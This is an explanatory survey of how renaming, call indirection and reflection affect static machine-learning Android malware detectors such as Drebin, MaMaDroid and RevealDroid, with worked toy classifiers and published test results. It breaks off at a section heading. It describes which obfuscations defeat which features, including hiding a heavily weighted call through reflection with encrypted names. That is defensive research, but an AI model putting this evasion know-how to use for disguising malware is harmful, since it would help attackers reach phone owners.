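# Obfuscation and reflection against static machine-learning malware detectors, and the case for runtime features

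## How malware classifiers read a program

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, running up charges, spying on a device's owner or taking control of the device. Antivirus companies long detected it by signature, a fingerprint of a file that analysts had already tied to a known threat. A slight change to the file can defeat a signature, so researchers turned to machine learning. They gather thousands of malicious and harmless ("benign") programs, measure properties of each one, and train an algorithm to tell the two groups apart by those measurements. The trained algorithm is called a classifier, and the measured properties, which it receives as numbers, are called features.

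Researchers get their features in two ways. Static analysis examines a program's files without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no damage), and records what it does. Features from that record are called runtime features. Hybrid systems use both methods. Most published detectors rely on static analysis, which takes fewer resources, but very different code can produce the same behaviour. Obfuscation exploits this by making a program's code harder to analyse without changing what it does, for instance by renaming its parts, rerouting its calls, or looking functions up by name while the program runs. Researchers dispute how much such changes reduce a static classifier's accuracy and whether runtime features are less affected, and they have published tests of these questions for a decade.

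### What an Android app contains

Most of those tests use Android apps, partly because Android is so widely used. *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection* (Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues, 2023) put Android's share at about 70% of 6.9 billion smartphone subscriptions. Owners can also install apps from outside the official Google Play store, which *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) described as an easy route for attackers. Samples are also easy to obtain, because researchers can download apps in bulk from AndroZoo, a public archive, and they share malware collections. *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* (Maganur, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers and found that 39 used the 5,560 malware samples that accompany Drebin. Using the same collection makes results easier to compare, but it ties much of the literature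 to malware from 2010 to 2012.

An Android phone installs an app from a single archive file, the Android package or APK. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, divide its contents into four parts:

- The manifest is a structured text file in which the developer declares the app's components, the permissions it requires (to read contacts, say, or send text messages) and the hardware it uses.
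- The bytecode is the app's main program, which the developer usually writes in Java or Kotlin and then compiles into instructions for Android's virtual machine. Free tools turn it back into a fairly readable listing, in which the names of classes and methods survive.
- Native libraries hold code for the phone's processor itself. Analysing them takes separate and heavier tools.
- Resources are images, screen layouts and other material that is not code.

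An ordinary desktop program has a single starting point. Android Developers' *Application fundamentals* explains that an Android app has no main function and that the system can start it at any of several components, for example when the user opens a screen or when the system announces that the battery is low. A static tool therefore has to find every place where execution might begin, and a dynamic tool has to trigger each one.

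### One app through a static detector

Suppose an app poses as a game and secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Drebin, the detector that Arp and colleagues designed to run on the phone, analyzes the app in four steps.

Drebin first extracts strings from the manifest and the disassembled bytecode in one pass and groups them into eight sets. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, app components, and the system events the app listens for. The other four come from the bytecode: API calls that Android guards with a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, API calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, and network addresses. An API call is a program's request to a function supplied by the operating system or its framework. The fake game's strings include the permission SEND_SMS and the API call sendTextMessage().

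The strings then become a feature vector, an ordered list of numbers. Drebin found about 545,000 different strings across all the apps in the original experiment, so each app's vector has that many positions, with a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 for each string it does not. Nearly all positions are 0.

Training happens beforehand, on a separate computer. A linear support vector machine treats each vector as a point in space and looks for the flat boundary that separates malicious from benign points with the widest margin. It gives each string a weight, which is positive if the string suggests malware and negative if it suggests a benign program.

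To classify an app x, Drebin adds up the weights of the strings it found, f(x) = Σ w(s) over every string s in x, and flags the app if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. Suppose SEND_SMS has a weight of 0.8, sendTextMessage() 0.6 and a common game component −0.4. The fake game then scores 1.0, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it. Drebin also uses the largest weights to explain the verdict to the user. In an experiment with 123,453 benign apps and the 5,560 malicious ones, it detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps. It took about ten seconds per app on a phone.

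The sum depends entirely on which strings the extraction step finds. Drebin does not look inside native libraries, and Arp and colleagues acknowledged that it cannot rule out malware that is obfuscated or loads more code after installation.

### Three ways to represent code

Drebin belongs to the largest family of static detectors, which work from lists of permissions and API calls. Each number in the list records either whether an item is present or how often it occurs. An app that uses the first of three API calls five times, the second four times and the third never becomes (1, 1, 0) if the list marks presence and (5, 4, 0) if it counts occurrences. Muzaffar and colleagues rebuilt 18 earlier detectors and tested them on 62,000 malicious and 62,000 benign apps, most of them from 2019 to 2021. Their best model on permissions alone used a subset of the 166 permissions and classified 94.9%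 of apps correctly. A model of the same type that used all 134,207 API calls of the current Android version reached 96.6%, and keeping only the 6,443 calls that varied most from app to app did not lower accuracy. Keeping too few calls can lower accuracy, though. An earlier detector that used only the 50 API calls most common in malware had a reported accuracy of 97.8%, but the rebuilt version reached 76.2%.

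A list loses the order and arrangement of calls. Any app with permission to record audio may use Android's media recorder, but an app that first checks which other apps are running and then starts recording is more worrying. A *call graph* keeps this information by mapping a program's functions, with an arrow from each function to those it calls. *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) turns such graphs into vectors. It extracts an app's call graph and traces every path from each entry point to get the sequences of calls the app could make. It then replaces each call with a coarser label. The simplest mode has 11 labels: nine for the top-level families of Android's own functions, such as "android" or "java", one for functions the developer wrote, and one for functions whose names are too mangled to identify. Finally, it computes how likely each label is to be followed by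 each of the 11. If "java" is followed by "java" three times and by "android" once, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting 11 × 11 = 121 probabilities form the vector. The coarse labels are meant to keep the vector stable as Google adds and removes individual functions.

The third representation, *instruction sequences*, goes below the level of calls. Every bytecode instruction begins with an opcode, a code for the operation it performs, such as moving a value or invoking a method. Researchers discard the rest of the instruction and count short runs of consecutive opcodes. The sequence A, B, C, D contains the two-opcode runs AB, BC and CD. Kang and colleagues, in *N-opcode Analysis for Android Malware Classification and Categorization* (2016), favoured the method because no expert has to decide in advance which features matter. However, the number of possible features grows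 rapidly with the length of the run. Muzaffar and colleagues counted 44,411 distinct runs of two opcodes in their apps and about 8.5 million runs of four, so they had to select a subset before training. Their best opcode model, on runs of five, reached 97.3%. It is harder to interpret than an API model because an analyst would not recognise a run of five opcodes as an action such as sending a message.

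### One app through a runtime detector

A runtime detector starts by installing the same fake game on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. *Analysis, Detection, and Classification of Android Malware using System Calls* (Shakya and Dave, 2022) describes a typical design. A script launches the app and feeds it simulated user events while a monitoring tool logs its system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An app has to make system calls to open a file, read from it or send data over a network, so the log records these actions whatever the code looks like.

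The trace is also converted into a vector, which in the simplest version counts how often the app makes each system call. The Linux kernel that Shakya and Dave describe has 393 system calls, so this vector has 393 positions, compared with 545,000 in Drebin's. The classifier is then trained and used as before. In Shakya and Dave's tests, k-nearest neighbours was the best classifier at telling malware from benign apps. It gives a new app the majority label among the training apps with the most similar vectors.

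The log has no entry for sendTextMessage(), only the low-level requests that such a call triggers, and a "read" looks the same whether the app is loading a picture or going through someone's contacts. The classifier therefore has to find patterns in the proportions and combinations of these requests. The log also covers only one run. Some malware waits for an event such as a reboot or an incoming message, and if the script never simulates that event, the log records only harmless behavior.

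Muzaffar and colleagues built a tool that keeps a richer runtime record, logging system calls, network traffic, error messages and API calls. Watching all of Android's roughly 130,000 API calls was too slow, so the tool can use static analysis to list the calls in each app, then watch those along with a fixed set of well-known ones. This part of the runtime record therefore depends on what the static analysis finds. On their apps, dynamic analysis brought a gain of about one percentage point, though it needs far more resources than static analysis. The gain is small, but it does not settle how the two kinds of feature compare when someone deliberately disguises the code.

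### Counting errors

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a malicious app that the classifier passes as benign, and a false positive is a benign app that it flags. A malicious app that it flags is a true positive (TP), and a benign app that it passes is a true negative (TN). With FN and FP for the counts of mistakes, the usual measures are:

- true positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of malware caught
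- false negative rate: FN / (TP + FN), the share of malware missed
- false positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign apps wrongly flagged
- precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real
- F1: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1

At the rates Arp and colleagues measured for Drebin, a detector tested on 100 malicious and 100 benign apps would catch 94 of the malicious apps, miss 6 and raise 1 false alarm. Its F1 would be 188 / (188 + 1 + 6), or 0.96. If the test included more benign apps, the same detector would raise more false alarms and its F1 would fall.

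| Malicious apps | Benign apps | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 1 | 99% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 900 | 94 | 6 | 9 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 94 | 6 | 99 | 49% | 0.64 |

The true and false positive rates are the same in every row. F1 falls because false alarms grow with the number of benign apps, so an F1 from a test set that is half malware is a poor guide to performance where malware is rare.

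Test sets are nonetheless usually close to half malware. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10% of apps in circulation are malicious, yet eleven of the twelve well-known detectors they examined were originally tested on sets with at least 37% malware. They rebuilt all twelve and trained them on balanced data. Drebin's F1 score was 0.918 on a balanced test and 0.650 on a test with 10% malware, and the F1 of each of the other eleven fell by at least 0.18. Drebin's accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, hardly changed (0.917 and 0.901). Accuracy reveals little here because a program that labeled every app benign would be 90% accurate on a test with 10% malware.

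These scores imply that on the second test, with 200 malicious and 1,800 benign apps, Drebin caught about 184 of the malicious apps and flagged about 180 of the benign ones, so about half its alarms were false. Its error rates were nearly the same as on the balanced test, so the larger share of benign apps explains almost all of the fall in its scores. Training on data with 10% malware raised the F1 to 0.722. By the same calculation, false alarms dropped to about 40, but missed malware rose from about 16 apps to about 65.

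Whether that is an improvement depends on where the classifier is used. Muzaffar and colleagues argue that a missed malicious app usually does more harm than a false alarm, which seems right for a single phone but is less clear for an app store. Google Play listed 4.2 million apps in 2025, so a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag roughly 42,000 of them.

### Obfuscation in ordinary apps

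Malware authors obfuscate to get past scanners and slow down analysts. Legitimate developers use the same techniques to make it harder for competitors to copy their code or for criminals to repackage a popular app with malware. ProGuard, a widely used tool that replaces the names in a developer's code with meaningless ones, comes built into Google's development environment.

Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated code and applied them to 548,967 apps from Google Play. The classifiers labelled about 56% of the apps as obfuscated, rising to about 66% among apps last updated in 2023 and about 93% among the 1,000 most popular. Nearly all of the obfuscated apps had renamed parts, and 81% had altered program flow. Wermke and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Investigation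 of Obfuscation Use in Google Play*, examined 1.7 million free apps and found that developers had obfuscated only 24.92% of them. Growth may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, since Niroshan and colleagues found rates of 50 to 55% for apps from 2016 to 2018. Wermke and colleagues also counted only obfuscation by the app's own developer, whereas Niroshan and colleagues computed their features over all the names in the package, which would include those in ready-made libraries that were already obfuscated.

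For malware, *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) cites Dong and colleagues' analysis of 114,560 Android apps, which found obfuscation in about 63.5% of the malicious ones. The figure for Google Play is 56%, so obfuscation is almost worthless as evidence of malice. If 10% of apps are malicious, learning that an app is obfuscated raises the chance that it is malicious only to about 11%. The two obfuscation rates come from different detection methods and different years, so the exact figure means little, but no plausible correction would make obfuscation by itself proof of malice. A classifier that treated it as proof would flag most of the popular apps on Google Play as malicious.

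Obfuscation can also cause errors in the labels that classifiers learn from. Researchers usually label large sets of apps by submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus scanners, and counting the alarms. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted an app as malicious at four or more alarms and benign at none. The scanners have trouble with obfuscated code too. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* cites earlier work in which obfuscation changed the malware family that scanners assigned to a sample in 60% to 75% of cases. A scanner can get the family wrong and still flag the sample as malicious, so this figure doesn't measure how often scanners miss obfuscated malware.

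## How renaming, call indirection and reflection change static features

An obfuscated app must still do what the original does when a phone runs it, which limits what an obfuscation tool can change. The tool can alter anything that matters only inside the app, such as the names of functions the developer wrote. It must preserve what Android expects in a particular form, including the permissions in the manifest and the names of the framework functions the app calls. Features that come from this fixed part tend to survive obfuscation. Renaming, call indirection and reflection alter different parts of the rest of the app, so a technique that ruins one detector's features may leave another's intact.

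### Renaming

Renaming replaces the names of classes, methods and fields, which Android bytecode stores as text. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes typical replacements, such as single letters like "a" or strings of look-alike characters like "oO00O0oo". Java also lets several functions share one name if their parameters differ, and some tools exploit this. In one app, Dong and colleagues found more than 46 functions with the same name.

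Suppose the fake game has a function called sendPremiumText(), which calls the framework's sendTextMessage(). A tool can rename sendPremiumText() to a() because the function and every call to it are inside the app, so the tool can change them all together. The tool cannot rename sendTextMessage(), because that function's code is on the phone and Android would not find it under another name. Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Light up that Droid!* that a tool also cannot rename functions that Android itself calls at fixed moments in an app's life, such as onCreate() or onPause().

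Renaming should therefore leave a list of permissions and API calls almost unchanged. The exceptions are features built from the developer's own names. Drebin records the names of an app's components, and renaming a component produces a string for which the classifier has no weight. Custom permissions can change too, since their names may depend on a class name. The damage is usually limited, because a name that occurs in only one app is of little use in classifying others.

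App packages often contain copies of Android or Java library code, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that the tools they examined renamed some of it along with the developer's code. This mistake changes API features that renaming should not affect, and it may break the app. The tools also reordered the methods in the file, which changed the counts of some opcode sequences even though the instructions were the same.

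### Call indirection

Call indirection inserts an extra function between a caller and the function it calls. If playLevel() in the fake game calls sendTextMessage() directly, the obfuscated version has playLevel() call a new function that only calls sendTextMessage(). The game still sends the message as before.

Call indirection moves each API call to a different function without copying it, so the call stays in the bytecode under its own name. A list of which API calls an app contains is therefore the same before and after, and so is a count of each call. The manifest does not change either.

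Call indirection adds intermediate functions to the code, and each one adds a node to the call graph and an edge leading to it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Learning-based Android Malware Detectors under Challenging Environments*, Gao, Huang and colleagues obfuscated a test set of 800 benign and 800 malicious apps and compared the call graphs. Call indirection increased the number of nodes by about 28% and the number of edges by about 19%, while renaming and reflection changed both by less than 0.2%. Call indirection also shifts opcode features, because each new function contains a call instruction, which makes opcode sequences that include one more common.

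Call indirection doesn't remove any information from the code, however. An analyst or a program can follow the arrows in the call graph from playLevel() through the new function to sendTextMessage() and recover the original relationship. But a detector has to be built to do this, and one that only counts arrows is not.

### Reflection

An ordinary call names its target in the bytecode, but with reflection the program looks up the target while it is running. It passes Android a class name as a string to get the class, passes a function name to get the function, and then has Android run that function. A single call to sendTextMessage() in the code is thus replaced by three calls to general-purpose reflection functions. Dong and colleagues detect reflection by searching for this sequence.

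Reflection has ordinary uses. Dong and colleagues give the example of an app that uses it to get battery information from a function that Android's developers chose not to expose. *Android Code Protection via Obfuscation Techniques* (2016) notes that developers can also use it to check whether a function exists in the phone's version of Android before calling it. Reflection alone therefore doesn't prove bad intent, although Dong and colleagues found that malware used techniques more advanced than renaming much more often than benign apps did.

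Whether static analysis can find the target depends on what the app contains besides the lookup. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (2026) lists strings, casts and runtime logs as the usual clues.

Reflective calls are easiest to resolve when the target's name is a plain string. If "sendTextMessage" appears in the code, a tool can trace it to the lookup and restore the missing edge in the call graph. DroidRA, which resolves reflection in Android apps, works this way. According to *Ripple* (2016), DroidRA handles a reflective call only if the class and function names are constants, and ignores it otherwise.

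A cast declares what type of object the program expects. *Ripple* introduces a tool of the same name that uses such type information to infer possible targets when the text naming them is missing. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) describes a tool called Solar, which uses a similar method and can also identify where it has probably missed a target.

An app can also store the name in encrypted form and decrypt it just before the lookup, so the string in the file is meaningless. Static analysis may still recover the name, because the key is either in the app or computed by it, but the tool has to work out what the decryption routine returns, and most tools do not. *DexLego* (2018) reported that three leading tools could resolve reflection only where the names were constant strings, and that some advanced malware used reflection with no name string at all. If a server sends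 the name while the app is running, the file does not contain it even in encrypted form.

Runtime logs avoid the problem, since Android must identify the function before it can run it. DexLego runs an app, records the target of each reflective call, and replaces the call with a direct one so that static tools can analyse the result. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a related approach in an automated system for finding security flaws in software. The system adds calls recorded during execution to its static call graph and, in simple cases, uses a language model to suggest likely targets. Recording recovers only the calls that a particular run reaches.

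Reflection cannot remove the need for a permission. Android checks that an app may send text messages when sendTextMessage() runs, however the app calls it, so the fake game still has to declare SEND_SMS in its manifest. Drebin also infers from the API calls which permissions an app actually uses, so hiding the call removes that inferred feature as well as the API-call feature. Packing, in which an app stores its code compressed or encrypted until it runs, removes far more of the code's features.

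### A toy classifier with a list of features

To see how these changes affect a verdict, suppose a linear classifier, which adds up weights as Drebin does, has only two features. The SMS permission has a weight of 1.0 and the SMS-sending call has a weight of 1.5. The classifier flags any app that scores above 2.0.

The fake game has both features and scores 2.5, so the classifier flags it. Renaming and call indirection change neither feature, so the score remains 2.5. Reflection removes the call from the list, so the score falls to 1.0 and the classifier labels the app benign, although its behaviour is the same.

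Giving the classifier a third feature, "uses reflection", can help it catch disguised malware but can also make it flag harmless apps. If the training data contain enough malware that hides its calls, the classifier may learn a positive weight for the feature, say 1.2. The disguised game's score then rises from 1.0 to 2.2, and the classifier flags it again. But the classifier also flags a harmless app that backs up the owner's text messages. That app has the SMS permission, never sends a message, and uses reflection to check which functions the phone supports, so its score also rises from 1.0 to 2.2.

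No choice of weights can fix this, because the game and the backup app have the same three values: permission present, sending call absent and reflection present. Any classifier that receives only these values must give both apps the same verdict. It can reduce mistakes by choosing the verdict that is right for most such apps, but it will still be wrong about the rest. Suppose 1,000 apps in a store request the SMS permission and 100 of them are malicious. If 40 of the malicious apps hide the sending call, and 300 of the harmless ones use reflection and have no sending call, then the new weight catches 40 more malicious apps but also raises 300 false alarms. Telling the two groups apart would take another feature on which they differ, such as a record of which apps actually send messages.

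The toy classifier would also make errors without any obfuscation, since it flags every app that openly sends texts. Real detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Onwuzurike and colleagues examined 164 benign apps that MaMaDroid had wrongly flagged. One was an "in case of emergency" app that sends messages to several of the owner's contacts, as much of the malware in their collection also does.

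### MaMaDroid's probabilities

MaMaDroid's features come from the call graph, so obfuscation affects them differently. MaMaDroid treats an app's labelled call sequences as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. For two groups j and k, the probability of moving from j to k is

P(j→k) = O(j→k) / Σ O(j→i), summed over every group i,

where O(j→k) is the number of times a call in group k follows one in group j. The probabilities that start from any one group add up to 1.

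The groups can be broad or narrow. Family mode is the simplest, with 11 groups. Package mode groups Android's and Google's functions by package, such as java.lang or android.telephony, and has 340 groups and 115,600 probabilities. Class mode has 5,973 groups and more than 35 million probabilities. Every mode keeps the two separate groups for code outside the framework, "self-defined" for the developer's functions and "obfuscated" for functions with mangled names.

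Renaming can therefore alter these features without changing any framework names. If MaMaDroid labels the developer's functions "obfuscated" instead of "self-defined", the probabilities that started from the "self-defined" group now start from the "obfuscated" group. Onwuzurike and colleagues saw this as an advantage because benign apps in their samples used much less obfuscation than malicious ones, so heavy renaming would make malware easier to recognise. Those apps date from 2010 to 2016, and the argument is much weaker now that more than half the apps on Google Play are obfuscated, as Niroshan and colleagues estimated.

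They also argued that inserting useless calls would barely change the probabilities, because MaMaDroid considers every call that an app could make. This is true when only a few calls are added. If 750 of an app's 1,000 calls go to the framework, the share is 0.75, and ten extra calls elsewhere reduce it only to 750/1,010, or 0.74. Call indirection is different because a tool may add a call for every call in the app, and each added call goes from one of the app's own functions to another.

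### A toy call graph

A second invented example has only two groups, the app's own functions and the framework. The fake game's functions make four calls. Three go to the framework, including the one to sendTextMessage(), and the fourth goes to another function in the game. The share of calls to the framework is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

Call indirection inserts an intermediate function into each of the four calls, so the caller calls the intermediate function, which then calls the original target. The app's functions now make eight calls, four to the app's own intermediate functions and four to the original targets, three of which are in the framework. The share of calls that go to the framework drops to 3/8, or 0.375, although the app uses exactly the same framework functions as before.

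Onwuzurike and colleagues got their best results with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Suppose one tree tests whether the framework share is above 0.5 and treats a high share as a sign of malware. The table shows the toy game moving from one side of that threshold to the other, next to the scores from the toy list.

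| Version of the game | List score (flagged above 2.0) | Framework share (flagged above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5, flagged | 0.75, flagged |
| Renamed | 2.5, flagged | 0.75, flagged |
| One intermediate function per call | 2.5, flagged | 0.375, missed |
| SMS-sending call made by reflection | 1.0, missed | 0.83, flagged |

In the last row, three lookup calls to the framework replace the SMS-sending call. Five of the six calls now go to the framework, a slightly higher share than before. The graph has lost its most important arrow, the one to the SMS-sending function, but the summary barely changes because it doesn't include which framework function each arrow points to.

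A tool that hides one heavily weighted API call can remove most of the evidence in a list of API calls, but rearranging the calls doesn't change the list. A coarse summary of a call graph changes little when any single call is lost, but a tool that reroutes a large part of the code shifts every number in it. The four-call game exaggerates both effects. In an app whose functions make 1,000 calls, 750 of them to MaMaDroid's "android" group, replacing one of the 750 with three lookups in the "java" group lowers the "android" share only from 0.750 to 0.748.

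### Fine and coarse graphs

Call indirection also affects the package mode, where it halves the probability of moving from the app's own functions to android.telephony, just as it halves the broader share. But in the package mode, whether a probability is zero is also informative, because most apps never call most packages and so most of the 115,600 probabilities are zero. Halving a small probability still leaves it above zero, so a decision tree that tests whether the app calls android.telephony at all gets the same result as before. In the family mode, almost every app calls "android" and "java", so the classifier has to rely on the exact probabilities, which call indirection changes.

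The tests by Gao and colleagues fit this explanation. Call indirection lowered the F1 score of the family mode by about half, that of the package mode by about 5%, and that of Drebin hardly at all. They attribute the family mode's loss to its coarse features. The same coarseness is meant to protect the features against changes in Android, so there is a trade-off between resisting new versions and resisting call indirection.

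The opposite case, in which reflection harms a list more than a graph, has less support. When Gao and colleagues applied reflection, the family mode lost about 14% of its F1 and Drebin only 0.2%. The mechanism in the toy example could still hold, because it requires the tool to hide heavily weighted calls, and general-purpose tools do not choose calls by weight. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that the API features that changed most under reflection were everyday text-handling functions such as toString() and append(), which would do little to help a classifier detect malware. Drebin can also rely on permissions and other strings in the manifest. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) cannot settle the question, because its tests combined call indirection and reflection with several other changes to the structure of the code.

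### Gaps in the call graph before any obfuscation

A call graph can also miss calls that nobody tried to hide. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) tests whether static graphs contain the functions that run, as a sound graph must. This is hard to achieve for Android apps because they have many entry points. If a tool misses one, the graph omits everything reachable only from there.

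Islam and Guan (2026), in *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, compared call graphs from five tools, including MaMaDroid's extraction step, with the calls recorded when apps ran. They began with DroidBench, a set of small apps written to test analysis tools. MaMaDroid's graphs contained on average 73% of the calls recorded for these apps, and 53% for the apps designed to test reflection. Androguard, which lists references between functions throughout the bytecode without first checking whether execution can reach them, recovered all the recorded calls.

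They then checked whether the graphs for 261 real apps included the functions that obtain or disclose sensitive data and had appeared in the runtime records. In a typical app, MaMaDroid's graph contained about 37% of these functions, against 78% for Androguard. The gap was especially wide for telephony functions, the kind the fake game uses. The apps' records contained 76 different telephony functions, of which MaMaDroid's graphs included 5 and Androguard's 73.

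The experiments ran the apps with random taps and swipes, so the records cover only part of what each app can do. The percentages include only functions that ran, and the others could raise or lower them. A more complete graph is also not necessarily more accurate, since it may include calls that can never happen. Gator, a tool that covered about 96% of the sensitive functions, produced graphs with a median of 1.7 million arrows, compared with about 14,000 for MaMaDroid.

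A classifier can be accurate even when its call graphs are missing edges. MaMaDroid trains on graphs with the same kinds of gaps as those it later classifies, and Onwuzurike and colleagues still measured an F1 of up to 0.99 on apps from the same period as the training data. Missing edges matter when obfuscation introduces gaps that the training apps did not have, because the classifier then receives a combination of feature values it has not learned to associate with malware.

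## 2013 to 2018: scanners fail simple tests, and static classifiers are designed to withstand obfuscation

Researchers first tested obfuscation on Android by running commercial scanners, which anyone could install, on altered malware. The scanners did badly, and in the following years several groups designed static classifiers that they hoped would do better.

### Ten scanners and six malware samples

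Rastogi, Chen and Jiang (2013), in *DroidChameleon*, downloaded ten anti-malware apps from Google Play in February 2013, including products from Symantec, Kaspersky and AVG. They chose six malware samples, each from a different family, that all ten products detected when unmodified. The samples dated from October 2011 or earlier, so the vendors had had more than a year to settle on signatures. One of the six sends premium-rate text messages, much as the fake game does.

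Rastogi and colleagues then altered each sample step by step and checked whether each product still detected it. They grouped the changes by how well they resist static analysis. The simplest changes rebuild the app's package without touching its logic. Others, including renaming and call indirection, alter the code, but thorough static analysis can still examine its logic. The most severe, such as reflection with an encrypted function name, can make part of the program impossible for any static tool to analyze. Every product eventually missed every sample. The researchers never had to combine more than two changes or use one from the most severe group.

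Vendors don't publish their signatures, so Rastogi and colleagues inferred them from which changes to the malware affected detection. They concluded that at least 43% of the signatures used nothing from the code, only things like file names, checksums and manifest entries. Nine of the ten products did not analyze the bytecode beyond matching text in it. The tenth seemed to compare the set of framework functions that each method calls, and call indirection changes that set.

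*Catch Me if You Can*, a longer version published in January 2014, compares these results with a round of tests from February 2012. In the earlier round, the simplest changes had defeated 45% of the signatures. A year later the figure was 16%, because vendors had begun to match names and strings inside the app. But renaming and string encryption alter those features, so they defeated the improved signatures too.

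### What the scanner tests left open

These tests showed that someone could evade each product, but they did not measure how often malware does. Rastogi and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their findings as statistical conclusions. Zheng and colleagues had run a related test called ADAM, with more than 40 scanners and a smaller set of changes. According to Rastogi and colleagues, the scanners in that test still detected a very high share of the altered samples. The two results are compatible, since a scanner can catch most altered samples and still miss one that somebody has adjusted until it passes.

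The ten-product test also included no benign apps, so a scanner that flagged every obfuscated app would have scored perfectly despite being useless on a real phone. Scanners return only a verdict, so researchers couldn't see how close a missed sample came to detection. They also couldn't retrain the scanners on obfuscated malware to see whether detection recovered.

Maiorca and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2015 with malware they had obfuscated in several ways. Dong and colleagues summarise its results as showing that scanners had improved in recent years. The cause of such an improvement is hard to determine by testing scanners from the outside, because better code analysis and new signatures for the altered samples would produce the same results.

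Rastogi and colleagues recommended static analysis of how data moves through a program to catch the changes that had evaded the scanners, since those changes leave the data flow intact. They considered run-time monitoring essential against reflection and encrypted code, but Android made it difficult because a scanner runs as an ordinary app without the right to watch other apps. They wanted Android to give scanners access to code after an app had decrypted and loaded it. Google already ran submitted apps in its own test environment, called Bouncer, but malware could recognise the environment or do nothing during the short run.

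### Drebin's designers on its limits

Most of the classifiers that followed were also static, and their designers usually compared them with Drebin. Two of Drebin's designers, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck, co-wrote *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), which describes the lack of dynamic analysis as Drebin's most obvious limitation. The paper adds that a static tool can detect the functions an app needs to load code dynamically, and that an app containing them should be analyzed dynamically.

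They were less concerned about reflection. The commercial obfuscator they studied replaces direct calls with reflective ones but leaves the names of Android's functions readable in the file, so they expected Drebin, which looks for strings, to keep most of its features. That expectation holds only while the names stay readable.

### RevealDroid: resolving reflective calls

*Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016) presents RevealDroid, a detector built from features expected to survive obfuscation. RevealDroid counts an app's calls to each Android function and to each package of functions. Renaming and call indirection should not change these counts. It also counts the calls that the app's native code makes to the operating system and to shared libraries.

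For each reflective call, RevealDroid works backwards through the code to where the app looks up the function's name, and then to where it looks up the class. It labels the call fully resolved if it finds both names, partially resolved if it finds only the function's name, and unresolved if it finds neither. Suppose the fake game calls sendTextMessage() by reflection. If both names are plain strings, RevealDroid counts a reflective call to that function. If the game encrypts the names, RevealDroid adds one to its count of unresolved calls, which the classifier can also learn from. Garcia and colleagues had noticed that apps with many unresolvable calls tended to be malicious.

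They considered five other kinds of feature and rejected all of them:

- Component names, because renaming changes them.
- The manifest's list of events that an app listens for, because an app can register for events in its code instead.
- Strings in the code that name such events, because an app can encrypt them. A classifier that used these strings missed up to 27% of malware with custom encryption.
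- Flows of sensitive data through the app, because they take too long to compute.
- Permissions, which they agreed would survive obfuscation but which added too little accuracy.

Garcia and colleagues also found that call indirection disrupted the data-flow tracing tools available at the time. The data flows survive call indirection, as Rastogi and colleagues had argued, but the tools could lose track of them.

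RevealDroid reached an F1 of 0.98 on 24,679 benign and 30,203 malicious apps without added obfuscation. Garcia and colleagues then used the tool from the scanner tests to obfuscate 1,188 malicious apps by adding call indirection, renaming classes, and encrypting strings and arrays. Apps that no longer installed after all of these changes received fewer. The test set also contained 869 unmodified benign apps. They compared RevealDroid with Adagio, which classifies apps by their call graphs, with MUDFLOW, which uses data flows, and with a partial reconstruction of Drebin.

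| Detector | Malware caught, original | Malware caught, obfuscated | Benign apps flagged, first test | Benign apps flagged, second test | Average F1, first and second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevealDroid | 98% | 95% | 12% | 28% | 0.96, 0.85 |
| Adagio | 98% | 54% | 24% | 27% | 0.90, 0.62 |
| MUDFLOW | 99% | 99% | 66% | 53% | 0.71, 0.74 |
| Drebin (partial) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.99, 0.25 |

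RevealDroid's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.85, but it detected almost as much malware as before. Most of the loss came from false alarms on unaltered benign apps. The likely cause is the change in training data, from about 4,000 malicious and 870 benign apps in the first test to 7,995 malicious and 878 benign apps in the second. A classifier trained on nine malicious apps for every benign one tends to flag too many apps as malicious. The 11-point drop therefore probably overstates the effect of obfuscation on RevealDroid. Adagio did lose much of its ability to detect malware, as expected for a detector whose features come from the call graph.

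The obfuscation in that test didn't include reflection, the technique RevealDroid was built to handle. Garcia and colleagues tested reflection separately. They trained RevealDroid on their whole collection and ran it on 1,109 malicious apps with reflection added, and it caught all of them. This test had no benign apps, though, and the training collection probably contained the originals of the altered apps. In another comparison, RevealDroid matched or beat the detection rates of 60 commercial scanners.

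### DroidSieve: traces of obfuscation as evidence

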